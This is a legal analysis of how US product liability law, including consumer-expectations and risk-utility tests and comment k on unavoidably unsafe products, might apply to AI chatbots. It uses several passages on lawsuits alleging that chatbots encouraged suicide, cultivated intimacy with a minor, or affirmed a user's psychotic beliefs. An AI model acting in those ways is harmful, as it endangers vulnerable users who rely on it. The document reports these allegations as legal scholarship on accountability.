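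It can be hard to get the consumer expectations test before a jury. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026), Mallory Harcourt had left the key fob in her new Tesla, and her two-year-old climbed in, put the car into drive and pinned her against a wall. She relied only on consumer expectations, and she lost in the California Court of Appeal without ever getting a jury verdict. The judges accepted that Americans may well expect two-year-olds to be unable to drive. But they wrote that nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product would be defective. They said the cases that do qualify mostly involve either an extreme malfunction or a familiar safety device in a familiar situation, such as a city bus with no grab bar within reach of a seat.

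OpenAI would presumably argue that a months-long conversation with a language model is at least as unusual as Harcourt's case of a toddler in a Tesla. The Raines allege, as Advocate summarises their complaint, that a reasonable consumer would not expect an AI to cultivate intimacy with a minor or to give instructions for suicide. The allegation about instructions seems strong, because people don't need to understand how a model works to expect that a homework helper won't coach a child in killing himself. In 1985 a California appeals court described accidents so bizarre that a juror might think, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." The claims about intimacy and flattery fit this description less well. Some people want a warm chatbot, and deciding how warm is too warm involves the kind of trade-off that calls for the risk-benefit test under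 *Soule*. Harcourt's defeat gives families a good reason to plead both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test.

### The Restatement (Third) and Florida's refusal

The 1998 Restatement, by contrast, requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if "the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Consumer expectations may be relevant when weighing the design's risks and benefits, but they are not enough by themselves to prove a defect.

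For a loader, this means hiring an engineer to show where the roll bar would go. A plaintiff cannot retrain a frontier model to show that a safer one was possible, because that would cost far more than the lawsuit is worth. Most would have to point to cheaper changes to the system around the model, a competitor's system, or the developer's own later version. Whether they can use the later version depends on the court. Federal courts generally exclude later fixes as proof of a defect, but California's state courts allow them in strict liability cases.

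Florida, whose law Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, rejected section 2(b). William Aubin breathed in dust from materials containing Union Carbide's asbestos while supervising construction work in the early 1970s, and decades later he developed an incurable cancer. A jury found for him, but an appeals court set aside his $6.6 million judgment, partly because the trial judge had not required proof of an alternative design. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), the Supreme Court of Florida ordered the judgment reinstated. It held that the consumer-expectations test serves the purposes of strict liability better than section 2(b) and that Florida plaintiffs do not need to prove an alternative design.

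Florida does not use only the consumer expectations test, though. The jury in *Aubin* was told that it could find a defect under either test, and the Supreme Court of Florida's *In Re* order on standard jury instructions describes them as alternative definitions. Lower courts have also looked for ways around *Aubin* when the product is complicated. A Florida District Court of Appeal (2020) approved an instruction on risks and benefits alone in a case about the Neptune 2, a medical device that a hospital had kept using under a certificate of medical necessity after a recall notice. The court reasoned that ordinary consumers would not be buying the Neptune 2 and would not have formed expectations about it (quoted in Daily Business Review, 2020). The federal Eleventh Circuit (2023) declined to say which test Florida applies to medical devices, because the plaintiff would have lost under both.

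The reasoning in the Neptune case fits chatbots poorly, because hundreds of millions of ordinary people use ChatGPT and companies advertise chatbots to them directly. An AI developer in Florida would still argue that its model is as complicated as any medical device, but a Florida plaintiff probably has a better chance than a Californian of reaching a jury on consumer expectations.

The two states also differ on timing. California jurors judge a design with hindsight, while Florida's instructions include an optional passage telling jurors to consider the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the company made the product. The difference could matter a lot for a model released in May 2024, such as GPT-4o, if the best safeguard against the harm was invented in 2026.

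### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot causes 20 serious injuries a year, and jurors value each at $10 million. Its developer could add a crisis-response safeguard that detects a user in danger, stops the conversation and connects the user to a person who can help. The safeguard would cost $50 million a year, including the usefulness lost when it mistakenly interrupts novelists and worried parents.

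Courts weigh the $50 million against the harm the safeguard would prevent, which is less than the full $200 million.

| Injuries prevented each year | Value of preventing them | Design without the safeguard | Chance that the safeguard would have saved a given victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $120 million | Defective | 60% |
| 8 | $80 million | Defective | 40% |
| 4 | $40 million | Not defective | 20% |

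If the safeguard prevents 12 injuries, a design without it easily fails the risk-utility test. If it prevents only 4, it costs more than it saves, so the design passes without it and, assuming there is no better safeguard, the danger counts as inherent risk. The break-even point is 5 injuries. These results depend on the dollar value of an injury, which jurors have to choose. At $15 million each, preventing 4 injuries would be worth $60 million, and the same design would fail.

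In the middle row, the design is defective, but based on the statistics alone, any one victim would probably have suffered the same injury with the safeguard in place. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and in *Soule* the Supreme Court of California agreed that a defect is not a legal cause of injuries that would have happened anyway. So in theory, the developer could win against all 20 victims if each sued separately. Chat logs make this less likely than it would be for a car crash, because an engineer can run the safeguard on the actual conversation and see whether it would have been triggered.

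Suppose nobody can say whether the safeguard would prevent 4 injuries or 12, which is realistic given how little good measurement there is. The developer would lose in California, where it has to justify its design, but win under section 2(b), where the family has to prove that the alternative was reasonable. The burden of proof may therefore decide more AI cases than the choice between the tests, at least until the evidence on safeguards improves.

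Even if everyone agrees on 4, a jury might still find that consumers expected better of the chatbot. In California, if the judge let the jury apply the consumer-expectations test, the developer could not use its $40 million and $50 million figures as a defense. A developer in that position could lose despite having won the economic argument, so it would have the most to gain from comment k.

### Harmful replies as malfunctions

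To the family of someone who died, a chatbot's encouragement of suicide looks more like a malfunction than a bad trade-off. Advocate calls it a design defect if the model worked as intended and a manufacturing defect if it malfunctioned. The manufacturing label fits badly, but a product can malfunction without being a faulty copy. If a new car's brakes fail as it leaves the dealership, jurors can infer that the car was defective without knowing whether the fault lay in the design or the manufacturing.

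Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, develops this idea in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), which he summarises on The ALI Adviser. The Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker manifestly intended. This gives sensible results for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when its sensors register certain physical triggers. If the airbag works as specified and a passenger still gets hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

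Geistfeld argues that AI developers tend to state their safety measures as outcomes to prevent, such as "filter harmful content". If preventing those outcomes is the intended design, every harmful reply that gets through departs from it, and the developer is strictly liable however careful it was. He calls the result a "perfection tax", because a company would be penalized for trying to make its product safer. Suppose the crisis-response safeguard prevents 12 injuries and misses 8. The developer would pay $50 million for the safeguard and $80 million for the 8 injuries, each of which would count as a malfunction. A rival with no safeguard would have stated no such goal, so it would avoid this strict liability, though it could still face an ordinary design claim.

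Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, a kind of warranty in tort law under which a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. A court would then ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a filter to catch everything, so one missed message would not automatically be a defect, but constant failure might be.

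Treating a message that an AI filter misses as a departure from the filter's intended design is attractive because it explains why some AI failures seem obviously defective and others do not. But there may be no departure. A court could just as well say that the developer intended the filter it actually built, including the error rate its engineers measured before release. A missed message would then be a known limit of the design, and jurors would evaluate it under the ordinary design tests.

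Warnings are a more serious problem. If a warning lowers what consumers expect, a developer might avoid liability for a danger it could have removed cheaply. California's court rejected the narrow reading of section 402A partly for this reason, since it did not want a product's poor reputation to reduce its maker's responsibility. Warnings also do little for people who never see them, such as Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, or for a child who clicks past them. *Soule* suggests that jurors often have no settled expectations about complex products. Advertised safeguards may be an exception, because the advertisements tell people what to expect.

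### Letting a malfunction stand as proof of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes bringing the idea of malfunction into negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide or agreeing with an evidently psychotic belief, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury with no further evidence that the developer was careless. Jurors could infer carelessness from the model's behavior but would not have to. Gladys Escola won her case against the bottler by the same kind of inference. A stronger version, resembling the rule in *Barker*, would make the developer prove that it was not negligent.

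The main reason is that witnesses are hard to find. People who understand the largest models often work for the companies that make them, or used to and may still own shares. Independent testers depend on those companies for access to the models. A family might obtain every relevant document and still find nobody able and willing to explain them to a jury.

Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of the user or other people. Encouraging a suicide would meet both definitions, while a discussion of how the ancient Stoics died, of the kind Mathias Habib's father complains about, might meet neither.

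Ramakrishnan is open to making developers strictly liable for such behaviour, but points out that product liability covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. Negligence law can also cover harm done by someone who stole a model from a developer's servers, or by a model that the developer was using internally.

One objection is that plaintiffs who do not have to prove carelessness will stop looking for it, and the public will learn less about how AI companies behave. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. Plaintiffs will also keep looking, because evidence of bad conduct increases damages. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini.

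A stronger objection is that one appalling conversation is weak evidence of carelessness. Jurors could infer carelessness in Escola's case because bottlers had a nearly infallible test for defects. Chatbot developers have no such test, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably produce some appalling conversations however careful its developer is. A jury would learn more from how often such conversations happen, compared with other developers' models, or from a failure that went on for months while the system kept detecting that the user was in danger. An appalling reply is a good reason to make the developer produce that information, which no one else is likely to have, but the reply alone seems too little for a verdict if the developer can show a low failure rate.

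Under the proposal, each family must also prove causation separately. If a missing safeguard would have saved 8 of 20 victims, no family can show that it would probably have saved their relative. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible about this, as they have been before. In a 1998 case, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may conclude that the negligence caused it. A court that followed Calabresi would let all 20 families reach a jury, including the 12 whom the safeguard would not have helped.

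Because the proposal belongs to negligence law, a family could use it even against a developer whose comment k defence had succeeded.

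## The rule for unavoidably unsafe products

In 1961, while the American Law Institute was debating a draft of strict liability for sellers, a member moved to exempt prescription drugs, arguing that liability would "stifle medical research and testing". William Prosser, the law professor drafting the section, agreed that this was a real problem and suggested addressing it in the comments. The members rejected the motion, then rejected another to put the exemption in a comment. The next year they approved section 402A with comment k, which most courts came to read as exempting prescription drugs. In *Brown v. Superior Court*, the Supreme Court of California called the 1961 discussion "rather confusing" (Mosk, 1988). *Generic Product Risks*, an article by Page that argues against the comment, reviews the same debate and finds the comment too ambiguous to settle whether section 402A covers dangers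 that come from a product's design or nature.

### What the paragraph covers

Judges have argued over most of the opening sentence of Prosser's paragraph, which the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site reproduces. The sentence describes "some products" that, in the present state of human knowledge, are "quite incapable of being made ..."

The word "some" suggests a limited group, and Bistline (1987) relied on it in *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories*, an Idaho decision about a childhood vaccine, to hold that the comment does not protect every drug. Prosser also wrote that such products are "especially common" among drugs, which suggests that he did not mean all drugs.

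Bistline assessed the state of human knowledge as of the day the company distributed the product, and held the company to what experts in its field knew or could have found out, even if its own staff had missed it. If someone develops a safer design, or new evidence shows that the risks outweigh the benefits, the seller loses the protection for whatever it distributes from then on. This is simple enough to apply to vaccines, which a company ships in doses. But an AI developer that runs one model for millions of people may be distributing it anew every day, in which case it would have to keep up with every new safeguard.

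The phrase "intended and ordinary use" is also easier to apply to a vaccine, which has one use, than to a product people buy for almost anything.

The comment's main example is the rabies vaccine, an extreme case because a bitten patient was certain to die without it. Bistline inferred that a product's benefits must clearly outweigh its risks, considering the value of the benefits, the seriousness of the risks, and the likelihood of both. But Prosser's closing sentence is much less demanding. It covers "an apparently useful and desirable product" with "a known but apparently reasonable risk", a description that a decent cough syrup could meet. A judge who starts from the closing sentence will therefore protect many more products than one who starts from the rabies vaccine.

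The comment also covers new and experimental drugs, whose safety nobody can assure because of "lack of time and opportunity for sufficient medical experience". Nobody yet knows the dangers of such a drug, whereas doctors knew the rabies vaccine's dangers well but could not remove them. Prosser would protect the seller of a new drug too, if the experience so far justifies selling it.

This passage is hard to reconcile with the closing words about a "known" risk. If only known risks count, a company that sold a new drug in good faith would lose its protection as soon as the drug caused unexpected harm, which is the situation the passage describes. Bistline resolved the conflict by reading "known" as describing the product's overall risk, which can include the chance of unexpected harm. He borrowed an example from a commentator, Schwartz, in which a company knows that its drug may slightly impair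 vision and the drug turns out to cause blindness. For the patient, there is little practical difference between a known risk that proves far worse than it looked and a risk nobody had thought of, so it would make little sense to protect the company in only one of these cases.

AI developers would probably find this the most attractive part of the comment, since they often release models without knowing everything the models will do. But it protects a seller only if the evidence so far justifies the sale, so a company must gather some evidence before selling.

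### Proper preparation and proper warnings

Comment k protects a product only if the seller has "properly prepared" it, meaning that the particular dose or unit came out as the company intended. Courts disagree about almost everything else in the comment, but they agree that it never excuses a manufacturing defect. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories' polio vaccine was supposed to contain only killed virus, but some lots contained live virus and gave people polio. The danger was avoidable, because other lots were safe. Under section 402A, the maker of a bad lot has to pay even if it was careful, however useful the vaccine is. Prosser conceded that nobody may be able to assure even the purity of an experimental drug's ingredients, but he repeated the preparation condition at the end of the comment, where it covers experimental drugs as well.

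The seller must also give proper directions and warnings. In *Brown*, Mosk limited this duty to dangers that the company knew about or could have discovered with the science available when it distributed the drug. He added that a prescription drug's maker must normally warn the doctor, who then advises the patient. Mass vaccination is different because there may be no doctor to pass the warning on. In *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories*, a California appeals court decision, Sabraw (1985) said that in such programmes the manufacturer must tell people directly and in plain language about the vaccine's foreseeable risks and any reasonable alternative.

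*Kearl* gives an example of an adequate warning. Before a clinic gave four-month-old Elizabeth Kearl an oral polio vaccine in 1978, her mother read a one-page sheet. It said that about one vaccination in four million permanently crippled someone, and that an injected vaccine with no known risk of paralysis was also available. She signed the consent form, and about four weeks later Elizabeth began to develop paralysis. A jury awarded $800,000. Her lawyers argued that the sheet should have said that the oral vaccine was now the most likely way to get polio, since it had driven out most of the natural virus. Sabraw held that the sheet was adequate, because the risks of taking and refusing the vaccine were both tiny and nearly equal, and a company could not keep rewriting its warning each time one risk overtook the other.

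Courts disagree about whether a seller is strictly liable for an inadequate warning. Sabraw thought that warning cases always depend on whether the company behaved reasonably, whatever judges call the standard. Bistline wrote that a seller whose warning is inadequate may be liable even if the plaintiff cannot prove negligence. In a 1996 drug case, the California Supreme Court quoted its earlier explanation for keeping liability strict, which was that users need the chance to avoid a product or use it more safely, whatever seems reasonable to the manufacturer. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because under each approach the company only has to warn about dangers it could have known about.

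### Courts that decide product by product

In *Kearl*, the trial judge had let jurors apply the ordinary design tests from *Barker* to the vaccine. Sabraw reversed the verdict because the judge should first have heard evidence, without the jury, on whether comment k applied. But he was also uncomfortable with the "rather routine and mechanical fashion" in which other courts had exempted drugs. He told trial judges to exempt a product only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

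1. Did the maker intend the product to confer an exceptionally important benefit, so that its availability was highly desirable?
2. Was the risk both substantial and unavoidable when the maker distributed it?
3. Did the public's interest in having the product available outweigh its interest in holding the maker to account through strict liability?

A substantial risk is a risk of death or lasting disability. A product that sometimes paralyses people can therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that causes only rashes cannot. This is because the exemption is meant to keep useful products on sale, and lawsuits over rashes are unlikely to drive a vaccine off the market.

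A risk is unavoidable if the maker designed the product to be as safe as science then allowed and no other product would have served its "full intended purpose" as well. Sabraw thought a judge could find the injected polio vaccine inferior to the oral one, even though the injection was available and had no known risk of paralysis, because the oral vaccine also stopped vaccinated people from carrying the virus to others. How a court describes the product's purpose can therefore decide the case. The developer of a general-purpose model would say that its purpose is to help with nearly everything and that no narrower, safer system can match that.

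New Jersey had taken a similar approach a year earlier. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a missing warning on an antibiotic, the state's supreme court said that judges should decide case by case whether a drug is unavoidably unsafe. It also made the company prove that it could not have known about the danger when it sold the drug.

Bistline's decision in *Toner* is the most detailed of these. Kevin Toner was three months old in 1979 when he received Lederle's vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP. He became permanently paralysed from the waist down. The pertussis part of the vaccine contained whole killed bacteria because nobody had isolated the component that gave protection. Another company, Eli Lilly, had sold a vaccine made from fractions of the bacteria, and the Toners argued that Lederle should have developed a similar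 one. Their experts said Lederle's vaccine was five times more reactive than Lilly's, but the studies had not shown that Lilly's caused fewer severe injuries, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later refused to relicense Lilly's vaccine.

Under *Toner*, comment k is a defence, so the seller must prove that its product was as safe as the best available testing and research allowed, that no feasible alternative design would have achieved the same purpose with less risk, and that the benefits appeared to outweigh the risks at the time. A court comparing designs considers their costs and benefits and any new danger the alternative would introduce. Bistline did not decide whether Lederle's vaccine qualified, because that would take a full hearing in a trial court.

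An Ohio court did answer that question for a similar vaccine made by Wyeth. Douglas (1988), in *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc*, agreed with his colleagues that Ohio judges should decide case by case, but disagreed with their conclusion that this vaccine was unavoidably unsafe. Judges who use the same method can thus disagree about the same product, which was one of the main reasons California gave up the case-by-case method.

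### Courts that protect every prescription drug

*Brown* concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Women whose mothers had taken it sued, alleging that it had injured them in the womb. The court unanimously held that a prescription drug's maker is not strictly liable for the drug's design, and it disapproved *Kearl*'s requirement that a judge first find the particular drug unavoidably dangerous. Mosk gave several reasons:

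- People may need a drug to relieve pain or stay alive, while a lawnmower or a loader makes work easier.
- Companies that feared large judgments might not develop or sell some useful drugs, or might hold them back for years of extra testing.
- Insurance and additional research could make drugs too expensive for the people who need them most.
- A company could not know in advance whether a drug would pass *Kearl*'s test. Years later, a judge might decide that the drug was not important enough, or that another drug would have done as well.
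- Judges in different courtrooms could disagree about the same drug. Within a single case, a judge and then a jury might weigh much the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

Mosk supported the point about cost with figures for the DTP vaccine. A dose cost 11 cents in 1982 and $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into a reserve for insurance. Lawsuits rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985. This is good evidence that litigation can threaten a product's supply. It is weaker evidence for *Brown*'s rule because, as Mosk acknowledged, almost every state was already following comment k when the price went up. He inferred that a harsher rule would have made things worse, which is plausible, but comment k had not prevented the price increase.

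Mosk also conceded that it seems unjust to give the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, the same protection as the makers of penicillin, but he knew of no way to treat them differently without discouraging research. He also doubted the companies' claim that nobody could redesign a drug like DES, since a chemist might remove a harmful component without making the drug less effective. *Brown* therefore protects drug makers whether or not a drug's dangers are avoidable. Mosk admitted that the comment's wording is unclear on this point and relied mostly on policy.

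Utah went nearly as far three years later. Ilo Grundberg shot and killed her 83-year-old mother and blamed Halcion, a sleeping pill Grundberg had taken that day. Durham (1991), in *Grundberg v. Upjohn Co*, held that the design of an FDA-approved drug cannot be defective unless the maker gave the agency inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information. Durham acknowledged "expanding the literal interpretation of comment k". She argued mainly that the FDA had already weighed the drug's risks and benefits. Its scientists review thousands of pages of data before approving a drug, and the agency can later require new labels or withdraw approval. A jury, by contrast, sees one injured patient and a few hired experts, and its verdict does not bind the next jury.

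Two of the five judges dissented. Justice Stewart objected that the rule gives skin moisturisers and cough remedies the same immunity as rabies vaccine, and he had evidence that the FDA overlooked reports of harm. It approved the arthritis drug Oraflex in April 1982 without realising how many such reports it had already received, and the maker withdrew it in August after reports linked it to 11 deaths in the United States and 61 in Britain. Justice Howe would have limited the comment to potentially lifesaving drugs for people who would otherwise probably die.

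Both dissenters cited a 1984 Wisconsin decision that accepted the exemption only where an emergency forces a company to sell a drug before testing it adequately. The Wisconsin judges found no emergency for DES, because other treatments for miscarriage existed and the company had had years to test the drug. Under that rule, a company that cut testing short to beat a competitor would get no protection.

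*Grundberg* is more useful than *Brown* for predicting what courts will do with other products, because Durham tied the protection to an agency's approval of designs. Her main argument doesn't apply to products whose designs no agency approves. *Brown* rests on the value of the product and the danger of scaring companies away, and any industry can make some version of that argument.

### The 1998 Restatement's rule for drugs

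Section 6(c) of the Restatement (Third) replaces comment k for prescription drugs and medical devices. A drug's design is defective only if its foreseeable risks are so great, compared with its benefits, that reasonable doctors who knew about both would not prescribe it "for any class of patients".

Section 6(c) falls between *Brown* and *Kearl*. In a 1981 case, a woman had taken a contraceptive pill with twice as much oestrogen as an equally effective pill from the same company. Under *Brown*, she would have no strict liability claim about the design. Under section 6(c), she might win, since a doctor who knew the facts would have no reason to prescribe the higher-dose pill to anyone. But if a drug benefits even one group of patients, everyone else loses their design claim. Thalidomide, for example, is now an approved treatment for a complication of leprosy, so a design claim against its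 maker would fail under section 6(c).

Supporters can answer that a drug that harms most people and saves a few should stay on the market for those few, and that doctors and warnings should keep it away from the rest. Critics reply that almost no patient can then win a design claim, and that doctors' prescribing is often worse than the rule assumes. The Supreme Court of Nebraska rejected section 6(c) in 2000, partly because it found no support for the rule in earlier cases, and decided to apply comment k product by product.

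Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, still argue in *Drug Design Liability* that letting comment k fall out of use would help produce a sensible system of liability. Section 6(c) of that Restatement could not help an AI developer, because it covers only prescription products.

### Two meanings of "unavoidable"

Courts disagree partly because "unavoidable" can mean two things. On a fixed-design reading, a court takes the product's design as given, so any injury from a correctly made product with proper warnings was unavoidable. On a feasible-design reading, an injury was unavoidable only if no practical change to the design would have prevented it without spoiling the product or making it too expensive.

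The U.S. Supreme Court justices argued over these readings in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a DTP vaccine in 1992. She began having seizures within a day and still had a seizure disorder as a teenager. Her parents claimed the vaccine's design was defective. A 1986 federal statute, which also set up a compensation fund for vaccine injuries, protects manufacturers from lawsuits over "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Congress had taken much of this language from comment k.

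Justice Scalia, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, adopted the fixed-design reading and rejected the claim. He reasoned that a company could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so the word "unavoidable" would be meaningless if plaintiffs could challenge the design. The statute also mentions manufacture and warnings but not design. And he thought the alternative reading was hopelessly vague, because it was unclear how much more expensive or less effective a safer vaccine could be and still count as feasible.

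Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, answered that some side effects cannot be avoided, because a vaccine without the germ that causes them would not work, but that others can. In her view, Congress's use of "if" the side effects were unavoidable implied that a court has to check. She rejected the objection that this test was too vague, since judges applying comment k had been deciding such questions for years. She also noted that the FDA does not require a vaccine to have the best available design, so without design lawsuits nobody would make companies keep up with the science.

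The ruling settled only what the vaccine statute means. Scalia said he did not need to consider the finer points of comment k, which he called a "hodge-podge of criteria and a few examples", and he noted that courts disagreed about it. State courts can still read the comment either way.

Some defence lawyers favour the fixed-design reading for the comment itself. Bexis (2011), who writes a blog on drug and device litigation, argues that the comment rules out design claims because an unavoidably unsafe product can be defective only in its preparation or its warnings. The middle of the comment supports this, since preparation and warnings are the only conditions it lists. But its opening sentence is about products that nobody can make safe, and on the fixed-design reading it would hardly matter whether anyone could make them safe.

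Outside medicine, the fixed-design reading would also classify far too many dangers as unavoidable. A mower with an unguarded hole would qualify because the hole would be treated as a fixed part of the design. In the earlier example of a crisis-response safeguard, all 20 injuries would count as unavoidable even if the safeguard would have prevented 12 of them at a reasonable cost. Under the feasible-design reading, only the other 8 would be inherent risk. A court might accept the fixed-design reading where an agency has already examined the design, but an AI developer without that kind of approval will probably have to show that no feasible change would have prevented the harm.

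### What the defence adds to the ordinary tests

Under the feasible-design reading, the test for comment k protection is much the same as the ordinary tests for a defective design, so how much a developer gains from comment k depends on which of those tests the state uses.

A defendant gains very little from the comment k defence under section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement. A plaintiff who proves that a reasonable alternative design existed has usually shown that the danger was avoidable, so the defence fails. Without that proof, the plaintiff loses anyway. The defence matters a little more in states that balance risks and benefits without requiring an alternative design, because it may allow a judge to end the strict liability claim before it reaches a jury.

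The defence helps more where the maker has to justify its design, as in California. It differs from the *Barker* test mainly in timing. Jurors applying *Barker* can use hindsight, whereas under comment k the product is judged as of the day of distribution, so a good safeguard invented later would count against the developer only under *Barker*. But a developer that has to prove every element of the defence may find that about as hard as defending its design. Durham cites a commentator who thinks a company would find it easier to rebut an ordinary design claim than to earn the exemption under *Toner*. A company that carried the burden on both would lose on both if the evidence were evenly balanced.

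Comment k makes the most difference under the consumer-expectations test, because it would allow the risk-benefit evidence that *Soule* excludes. The maker could show that the product was valuable and that nobody knew how to remove the danger, even if an ordinary user would not have expected it.

A developer that wins on comment k can still lose on negligence. In *Toner* the jury, instructed to consider ordinary people's expectations, found that the vaccine was not defective, but it found Lederle negligent and set damages at $1,131,200. Lederle argued that the comment's principles should also cover negligence, but Bistline disagreed. He observed that the two inquiries weigh nearly the same things, so a company that meets the comment's conditions will often have acted reasonably. But a jury decides negligence, and it may see the evidence differently from the judge who granted the exemption.

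The table shows how much the defence adds to each test for a design defect.

| Test for a defective design | What happens without the defence | What the defence adds if judges decide product by product | What it adds if the state protects the whole class of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable alternative design, as in section 2(b) | The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable safer design existed | Almost nothing, because that proof also shows that the danger was avoidable | It ends the claim even if a safer design existed |
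| Risk-utility, where the plaintiff has the burden and needs no alternative design | The plaintiff must prove that the risks outweigh the benefits | A little, because a judge may end the claim before a jury weighs the design | It ends the claim without any weighing |
| Risk-utility, where the maker has the burden, as in California | The maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, judged with hindsight | A good deal if a safer design appeared only after distribution, and otherwise not much | It frees the maker from having to justify the design |
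| Consumer expectations | The plaintiff must prove that the product was less safe than ordinary users expect, and the maker may be unable to argue costs and benefits | The most, because the maker can show that the danger was unavoidable and worth accepting | It ends the claim whatever users expected |

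## Whether the rule reaches products other than medicines

The wording of comment k leaves room for products other than drugs, but Hoffman's *Unavoidably Unsafe Products* (1993) found that most products that had qualified were pharmaceuticals. Lawyers who defend AI companies also seem to expect little from the rule. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a guide from the defence firm Arnold & Porter, covers causation, safer alternatives, warnings and misuse but never mentions comment k. No court appears to have applied the comment to software, so the nearest guidance comes from cases about asbestos, blood and pesticides.

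### Asbestos insulation

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He testified that at the end of the day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls", and that he and the other insulators believed it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before the trial. A jury found six manufacturers strictly liable, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

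Judge Wisdom wrote that asbestos insulation could be seen as unavoidably unsafe, and that strict liability might be inappropriate for commercial products, as well as drugs, that were both exceptionally useful and undoubtedly dangerous. An AI developer might cite that passage in its defense. But Borel's side had called the insulation unavoidably unsafe because comment k requires the seller of such a product to warn people, and none of the manufacturers had warned the insulators. Wisdom accepted that the insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it, but he still held the companies liable because a worker has the right to decide whether to take the risk.

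He also held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and required it to test its own product. None of the manufacturers had tested how the dust affected the people who worked with it. In 1965 outside researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. A developer that relies on *Borel* should therefore expect questions about how hard it looked for the danger.

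### Infected blood

Courts split over whether comment k covered transfused blood that gave patients hepatitis. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to apply the comment even if no test could have found the virus. It limited the comment to products that are "not impure" and compared infected blood to contaminated food in a sealed can, whose seller is liable even though nobody could have seen the contamination without opening the can.

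The Supreme Court of Colorado reached the opposite conclusion in *Belle Bonfils Memorial Blood Bank v. Hansen* (1983), the case of Muriel Hansen, who caught hepatitis from a transfusion in 1971. Justice Dubofsky pointed out that the original rabies vaccine was impure too, because its makers grew it on animal brain tissue or duck embryos and could not filter out all of the tissue. If the rule excluded impure products, it would exclude the comment's main example. According to the Kentucky decision *McMichael v. American Red Cross*, a New Jersey court had already called the Illinois reading far too narrow.

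Dubofsky required the blood bank to prove four things:

- The product's usefulness greatly outweighs its risk.
- The risk is a known one.
- Nothing else could provide the same benefit.
- Nobody could have avoided the risk with the knowledge available at the time.

She added that the benefit should reach the vast majority of users. The bank had proved the first two points, but it still had to show that whole blood had no substitute in 1971 and that its testing, donor screening and warnings matched the best methods then known. Hepatitis was at least ten times as common after transfusions from paid donors as from volunteers, so Hansen could argue that the bank should have used a safer source. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a developer that cannot spot a harmful reply in advance may still have had a choice about its training data.

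Blood is the product in these cases most like a chatbot. Most units were harmless, a few were dangerous, and the seller could not reliably tell which. In 1971 a test caught hepatitis B only 26% of the time, and no test existed for the type that Hansen probably had. Dubofsky held that the known risk was that any unit might be infected, and that the bank did not need to know the condition of a particular unit. This would help an AI developer that knows some conversations will go badly wrong but cannot predict which. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in one of the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. Under Dubofsky's reasoning, that ignorance would not rule out comment k if OpenAI knew that its chatbot might encourage violence and had warned people about it.

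The comparison with blood is weaker on need. Dubofsky stressed that a patient who needs blood has no real choice about accepting it, and that strict liability exists partly to drive some dangerous products off the market. Few people need a chatbot in that way, and those who do can choose among several. The ruling also had little effect on later transfusions, because Colorado and 43 other states had by then passed statutes protecting blood suppliers from most claims that did not involve carelessness.

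### Pesticides

In the summer of 1993, three men fell ill after working with the insecticide Phosdrin in apple orchards in Washington state. Growers had wanted a replacement for another aphid killer, Phosphamidon, whose maker had let its federal registration lapse. The Environmental Protection Agency had registered Phosdrin and approved its label. The state had adopted emergency rules that restricted how growers could apply it and required that training be available. Eleven weeks after the rules took effect, the state suspended its use on tree fruit.

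A federal appeals court asked the Washington Supreme Court whether a pesticide could ever be unavoidably unsafe. In *Ruiz-Guzman v. Amvac Chemical Corp* (2000), Justice Bridge answered yes, because nothing in the comment limits it to drugs, but refused to protect pesticides as a class. A class exemption would remove any reason to make pesticides safer for people, since no pesticide is safe. Bridge also rejected a comparison between growers and doctors, because a doctor considers the health of a particular patient, while a commercial grower may not weigh the risks to farmworkers as independently.

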